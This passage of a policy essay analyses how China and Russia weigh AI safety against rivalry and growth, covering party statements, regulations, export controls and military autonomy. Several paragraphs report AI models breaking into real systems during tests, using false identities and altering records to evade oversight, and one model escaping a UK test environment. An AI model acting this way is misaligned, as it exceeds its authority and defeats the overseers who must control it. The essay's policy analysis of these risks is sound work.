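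Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, expected this outlook to limit what China would offer in talks with Washington. He told Kuo that Beijing saw AI safety as a matter of rivalry and would never give up its political security for an international agreement. Daniel Remler had doubted that a warning about runaway AI would lead Beijing to negotiate. He had even more reason for doubt if Chen was mainly warning about the United States.

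Fu Xiaoqiang later made a similar case for more AI. He runs the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank connected to Chinese intelligence. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper on 26 November that technology was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. He proposed a national network that would use AI to combine data from across the state and detect threats in real time. The KGB had similar hopes for RYaN, but RYaN did not fulfil them. Fu did warn that AI could create and amplify risks as well as detect them, though his examples were deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms.

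Chinese officials could also fear that an American system will escape and damage China. Speeding up China's own AI development would not remove that danger, although better defences might reduce the damage. Early warning would help more. After the September summit, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

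### Technical officials and *Qiushi*

Researchers at state institutes write about loss of control more concretely than Chen does. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (October 2026), Hu Naying discussed recent cases in which AI models broke into real systems during tests, used false identities and altered records to avoid oversight. Hu is deputy head of safety governance at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. The academy's tests had found that some leading models would exceed their authority and attack real systems under certain conditions.

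Hu concludes that safety measures are lagging behind what the models can do, but that these incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own. The article recommends independent testing before release and human confirmation for operations involving money, important data or industrial equipment. Hu also points out that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting it.

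An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, went much further on 16 November. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid surge in AI capability), AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), which covers the article and Chinese reactions to it, reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau adds that some Chinese readers read the term *zhineng baofa* more loosely as "intelligence burst", and that the article does not call for slowing down.

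The resemblance to the 2025 framework suggests that the idea of a sudden jump in capability had spread from a technical regulator to *Qiushi*, a journal the Party uses to instruct its officials. This doesn't mean the leadership had changed its policy, since *Qiushi* also publishes articles that give an author's or the journal's own view.

Others close to the state have resisted slowing down. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed AI laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by TASS. He said China should not restrict AI merely because of various fears. But he would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, so he disagrees with the *Qiushi* article more about how widely to guard against the danger than about whether it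 exists.

### Human control of nuclear and military decisions

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials later described a broader but looser understanding. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. According to Thibodeau, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

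The Chinese government's short record of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail, so the evidence for the newer pledge rests mainly on what Trump and Bessent told reporters, and both had a political interest in returning with an agreement. Trump's other remarks make it harder to know what he thought he had agreed to. Interfax-Ukraine reports that at the same summit he rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain superintelligence, though he accepted that the technology needed careful watching.

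Bessent's word "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who approves a machine's list of targets is involved, even if he has no time to check it. Podvig raised the same doubt about Perimeter.

The nuclear pledge currently constrains Xi little because China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, so a machine could not launch most of them anyway. If China adopts launch on warning, the pledge will become harder to honour because leaders will have only a few minutes to decide. Chinese diplomats have also urged restraint in the use of AI in conventional forces. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, asked governments to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race. That month Chen wrote that whoever could use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely would hold the initiative on the battlefield.

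### How far the statements reveal belief

Xi has called for human control of AI mostly at international events, where it helps him present China as a responsible power. The call also suits a country that is behind in AI. At home, in a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" but stressed national mobilisation, self-reliance and practical applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Chen's article quotes from the same instructions. Xi's remarks at the session are probably better evidence of his priorities than a speech on the White House lawn, though they predate the incidents that alarmed officials in 2026.

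Officials also repeat a leader's phrases out of duty. Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling (2026), academics writing in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, quoted Xi's questions from Shanghai in full and mentioned preventing loss of control in a single clause. The rest of their article was about helping developing countries gain access to AI. A count of official references to loss of control would include theirs, although it is little evidence of what anybody fears.

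Foreign-language outlets are even less reliable guides to what the leadership believes, because their purpose is to influence readers abroad. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) introduced an interview with Zeng Yi under the heading "Better slow than sorry". That November, the Party tabloid Global Times ridiculed a New York Times contributor's suggestion that China would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. Its article, *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI*, insists that China's rapid progress comes from sound policy and that its AI will remain "secure and controllable". The appearance of both articles in state media shows only that the Party allows both positions.

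The *Qiushi* article carries more weight because the journal's main readers are Party officials, who have little need for a diplomatic gesture. But it appeared three days before Xi met Trump, which is a reason for some caution. The 2024 framework came out two years before the September summit, so it is harder to dismiss the whole subject as preparation for talks with Trump.

These texts are fairly good evidence that China's leaders know of the danger. Nothing comparable survives for Brezhnev and the germ weapons programme. But the texts do not show how likely Xi thinks the danger is, or what he would give up to avoid it. He could say that AI must stay under human control whether he put the chance of losing it at one in a thousand or one in five. What his government requires of Chinese laboratories, and what it lets them build, is better evidence of his own estimate.

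## Is rivalry already costing China and Russia control over AI?

Since 2023 the Chinese government has eased some of its AI rules, and at least one leading Chinese laboratory plans to build systems that improve themselves. The government has also added controls on AI agents and proposed limits on exporting advanced models. This record is due partly to fear of the United States, but at least as much to the wish for economic growth. No known accident has forced Beijing to choose between safety and speed. Russia has gone further in its war in Ukraine, where it has reportedly used drones that can pick targets without an operator.

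### The 2023 rules, before and after

China's internet regulator issued draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The July version was much looser, and six other agencies, including the state economic planner and the science and industry ministries, joined the regulator in issuing it.

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
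|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must stop it promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
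| Scope | Developing and using products that serve the public | Exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No amounts, only references to existing laws |

Both versions banned content that threatens state power. Both also required a security assessment before release, though the final version limited this requirement to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

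Some of the loosened rules had been impossible to follow. A language model composes text by predicting likely words, so no developer can guarantee that every sentence is true. Dropping the demand for such a guarantee is poor evidence that rivalry overrode caution.

The exemption for work that never reaches the public is more relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule that applies only from public release would not cover a similar test in China. But the exemption spared universities and companies that used AI privately, and there is no sign that the drafters had this danger in mind in 2023. If they did not know of the risk, they cannot have accepted it to keep up with a rival.

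### Catching up first

In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), researchers at China's top labs said they were months or more behind the Americans, and some saw an existential threat as a distant concern. Zilan Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI, told the newspaper that people in American labs may see more dangerous things because their systems are more advanced. She also said Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of evaluating how AI affects society.

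Beijing's reaction to Claude Mythos is the best evidence that American progress drives Chinese decisions. When Anthropic released the system, Chinese officials were alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. In August the Chinese company Z.AI claimed to have done so. Officials had a defensive reason to hurry, since a foreign model that finds flaws in Chinese networks is a danger whether or not China has its own. They also had few safer options, because Anthropic restricts access to its models in China, so Chinese defenders could not simply buy the same tool.

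Z.AI has a riskier plan. In July its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on the "Touch High Project", an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. People may find it harder to follow or correct what such systems are doing. Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

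That promise is hard to believe fully. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that the company, also known as Zhipu, has delayed releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips. A company short of computing power will be under pressure to use what it has on stronger models. Still, Tang's speech shows that he knew about the danger and thought his staff should hear about it.

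Three months before Tang's speech, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, gave Congress a different picture. Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI across manufacturing, health care, scientific research and government. He contrasted the more than $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI.

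Chan and Tang could both be right, since a government can care most about factories and hospitals while one of its companies pursues self-improving AI. The government has not publicly objected to Tang's plan. The low spending is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because Chan himself attributes much of it to American export controls and a shortage of capital, which may limit spending even if China wants to race.

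China is trying to remove the constraint. Chan reports that domestic chips took 41 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia held at least 90 per cent before 2023. He thinks American export controls prompted Chinese leaders to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. If Chinese laboratories eventually get all the chips they want, what the government lets them build will be much better evidence of how cautious it is.

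### Giving the models away

Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run or modify them. Chan sees these releases as a way to win users abroad, since the models are free and developers can adapt them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that openness won Chinese laboratories trust and recognition while they were behind the leaders, but cost them revenue.

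A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once copies are on other people's computers. The Party loses some control too, because users can retrain a model to ignore Chinese censorship. In 2025 the American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 model. The Party presumably found the loss tolerable because most people in China use AI through services it can still supervise.

Criminals can also use the published models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But open models can also help defenders. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used a Z.AI model to analyse the July attack after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Neither case is a loss of control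 of AI, because people were using the models for their own purposes.

By November 2026 some companies were becoming more careful. Alibaba unveiled the latest version of Qwen, its flagship model, without publishing the parameters. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, warned that models would soon be able to do real harm in cybersecurity and later in biology. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, called removing offensive material from training a good compromise, but no method yet eliminates the risk.

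The government had signalled its own concern on 16 October, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list. According to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The restrictions are still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

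The draft would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code on its own. Companies would also need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- at least two trillion parameters
- performance that ranks among the world's leaders, which officials define as the top ten on public evaluations

ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had crossed the first threshold as of 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that much computation. Four Chinese models had crossed the second threshold.

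The commerce ministry listed keeping AI "always under human control" among its aims in answers published with the draft rules. But in the same answers it promised almost automatic licences to companies that publish a model openly, after which the model can't be recalled. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules take effect.

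The draft also does not limit what a laboratory may build inside China. It would mainly stop foreigners from acquiring valuable Chinese technology. For a similar reason, the authorities had ordered Meta that spring to unwind its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets that decision as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive.

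### Rules for AI agents

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are better evidence of caution about the technology itself. They require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A company that could do all this reliably would have much of what it needs to prevent a loss of control.

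The agencies that wrote the guidelines also wanted people to use more agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) links them to Beijing's push for widespread use by 2027. Control and wider use are compatible, since customers are more likely to buy an agent they can stop, but they will conflict if checks slow adoption and local officials still have to meet the 2027 target.

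Chinese regulators also review chatbots before companies offer them to the public. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the required registration. The technical standard for the review, published in 2024, lists 31 risks, mostly about content, such as politically forbidden text, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The review can delay a launch, so the government accepts some commercial cost for the sake of control, but the standard does not list the risk of a system escaping its operators.

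Planned rules may go further. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, announced safety standards for AI models from development to use. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reported that he also expected developers to disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities. If the standards cover training and internal tests, they will close the gap that the 2023 rules left. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the same announcement, adds that companies will get transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes" where they can experiment under lighter rules.

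China still had no dedicated national AI law as of early November, according to Caixin. It also has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

### Rivalry, profit or growth?

Officials who feared the United States above all would relax the rules on the strongest models and the laboratories that build them, while those who cared most about growth would help ordinary businesses use AI. If profit were the main force, companies would release open models while doing so won them customers and stop when they could earn more by charging.

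Most of the official loosening looks aimed at economic growth. The 2023 changes helped any company with a chatbot. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules to make data easier to use in AI. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, a company that had taken reasonable precautions could cite those precautions under the draft to reduce or escape liability for harmful output. A bank with a customer service tool would benefit as much as a laboratory working on self-improving AI.

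Rivalry is clearest in chips and in the response to Mythos, where officials reacted directly to American actions. The open-weight releases began mainly as a commercial strategy. Alibaba may also have withheld its flagship for commercial reasons, although it did so shortly after the government's warnings.

These motives overlap, since Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. But growth also helps the Party stay in power at home, so a Chinese leader would have reason to spread AI quickly even if the United States had no AI industry. Rivalry probably affects the pace of a few leading laboratories more than the rules for everyone else.

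### How each government misreads the other

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans overrate China's progress because they mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips. Americans also worry about Chinese researchers returning home, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

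She is probably right that some American fears are exaggerated, but China may still be close enough to matter. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the leaders, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months. If a laboratory found a way to make AI improve itself rapidly, a nine-month lead might be decisive, or espionage might erase it. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, and a government that cannot answer that question can always claim that it is too early to slow down.

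Chinese leaders have less reason to overrate American capabilities, because the United States is ahead, but they may misjudge American motives. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow AI development "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold back a rival. China had some grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep restricting chip exports to China while the industry slowed down. But he had also committed his own company to outside monitoring, which suggests he was not trying to mislead Beijing.

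Some Americans have the opposite suspicion. Republican congresswoman Kat Cammack, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, thinks Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Trump adviser David Sacks told Fox News that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify a promise from Beijing anyway, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Each side can therefore dismiss the other's warnings as tactics.

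Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, says in Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that American anxiety about China could push safety aside, a point close to Qian's. This applies to China as well, where anxiety about the United States leads engineers to put off worrying about AI until they have caught up.

Chan told The New York Times that Chinese leaders do not regard AI as an existential threat. He thinks that because Chinese companies have limited computing power, the leaders believe AI that can improve itself without human control is a long way off. This may be the most dangerous misjudgement, because an American system could escape human control and reach China long before a Chinese laboratory built anything comparable.

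### A Chinese model in a British test

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could escape a test environment meant to contain it. Ding and Anderson report that, unlike some American models that year, it did not try to break into other companies' websites. The researchers concluded that the model lacked cybersecurity controls.

The test put little pressure on the Chinese government. The model escaped in Britain, apparently without harming anyone, and British researchers made the result public, so Chinese officials did not have to compensate victims or conceal anything. Moonshot's next model had weaker offensive abilities. The company may have been responding to the test, the proposed export rules or both.

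An AI accident in a Chinese laboratory would reveal more, particularly if it damaged somebody else's network. The laboratory would have to decide whether to report it, and the regulator whether to stop a programme that officials had been urging to catch up. The army officers at Sverdlovsk faced a similar choice in 1979 and kept the truth from the doctors. Wang's promised disclosure rules could produce a better outcome, but only if companies expect milder treatment for reporting an accident than for hiding it.

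American companies gave Beijing a warning during the summer when they disclosed several attacks by their own models. In September, China's regulator issued its 2026 safety framework, in which it noted that AI was increasingly capable of deception. The foreign ministry denounced calls for a slowdown the same day. So far the Chinese government has added safeguards without slowing AI development, and nothing has yet happened in China that would force it to choose between safety and speed.

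### The Chinese army wants speed, the Party wants obedience

Chinese military planners want AI because it can speed up decisions. In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on a DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. These figures come from the system's developers, and a fast assessment may still be wrong, but they show the speed Chinese military researchers are aiming for.

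The Party's way of commanding the army is slower by design. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and Party committees decide important matters together, which makes it harder for one officer to turn his troops against the leadership. An AI system that recommends a strike within seconds leaves little time for a committee to deliberate. If officers follow its advice because the enemy is moving just as fast, the committee will lose much of its power even if no machine disobeys an order.

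Xi could also use AI to tighten his control over the army. Software that gave Beijing a live picture of each unit would let him direct officers he does not trust, and he seems to trust few of them. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, his most senior general. A leader who distrusts his commanders might want AI to replace their judgement but not to act without his approval. The Soviet high command similarly refused a fully automatic version of Perimeter. There is no public evidence that the Chinese army has authorised machines to use major weapons on their own.

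### Russian drones that choose their own targets

Russia uses autonomy in Ukraine because both armies jam the radio signals that operators use to guide most small attack drones. A drone that can recognise a target and steer itself for the last stretch can still hit it after the radio link fails.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone called the V2U that could search for and select targets on its own. It ran on a small Chinese-made computer containing an Nvidia processor. Ukraine has reason to stress foreign components because it wants other governments to restrict their sale, but its specialists had examined captured drones. Their description does not show how often Russian troops use the autonomous mode or how well it works.

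Some Russian drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps the operator in control until impact. They are safer than autonomous drones, whose software may mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. But the cable limits range and can snag or break, so commanders have a reason to want autonomous drones as well, despite that risk.

The pressure on Russia comes more from Ukraine's defences than from fear of falling behind the United States. Ukraine has made similar choices, although its leaders answer to voters. Its security service reported that some of the drones it used to attack Russian air bases in June 2025 switched to AI guidance after losing their signal. If a democracy and an autocracy both turn to autonomy under jamming, the war is a better explanation than the type of government.

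These drones also pose little danger to Vladimir Putin's power. Each carries a small warhead and destroys itself on its only flight, so a faulty one may kill the wrong people but cannot take over an army. No Russian laboratory is among the leaders in advanced AI, and no system Russia is known to have fielded could escape human control and resist correction. As with Burevestnik, the risk falls on people other than Putin, here the soldiers and civilians near the front.
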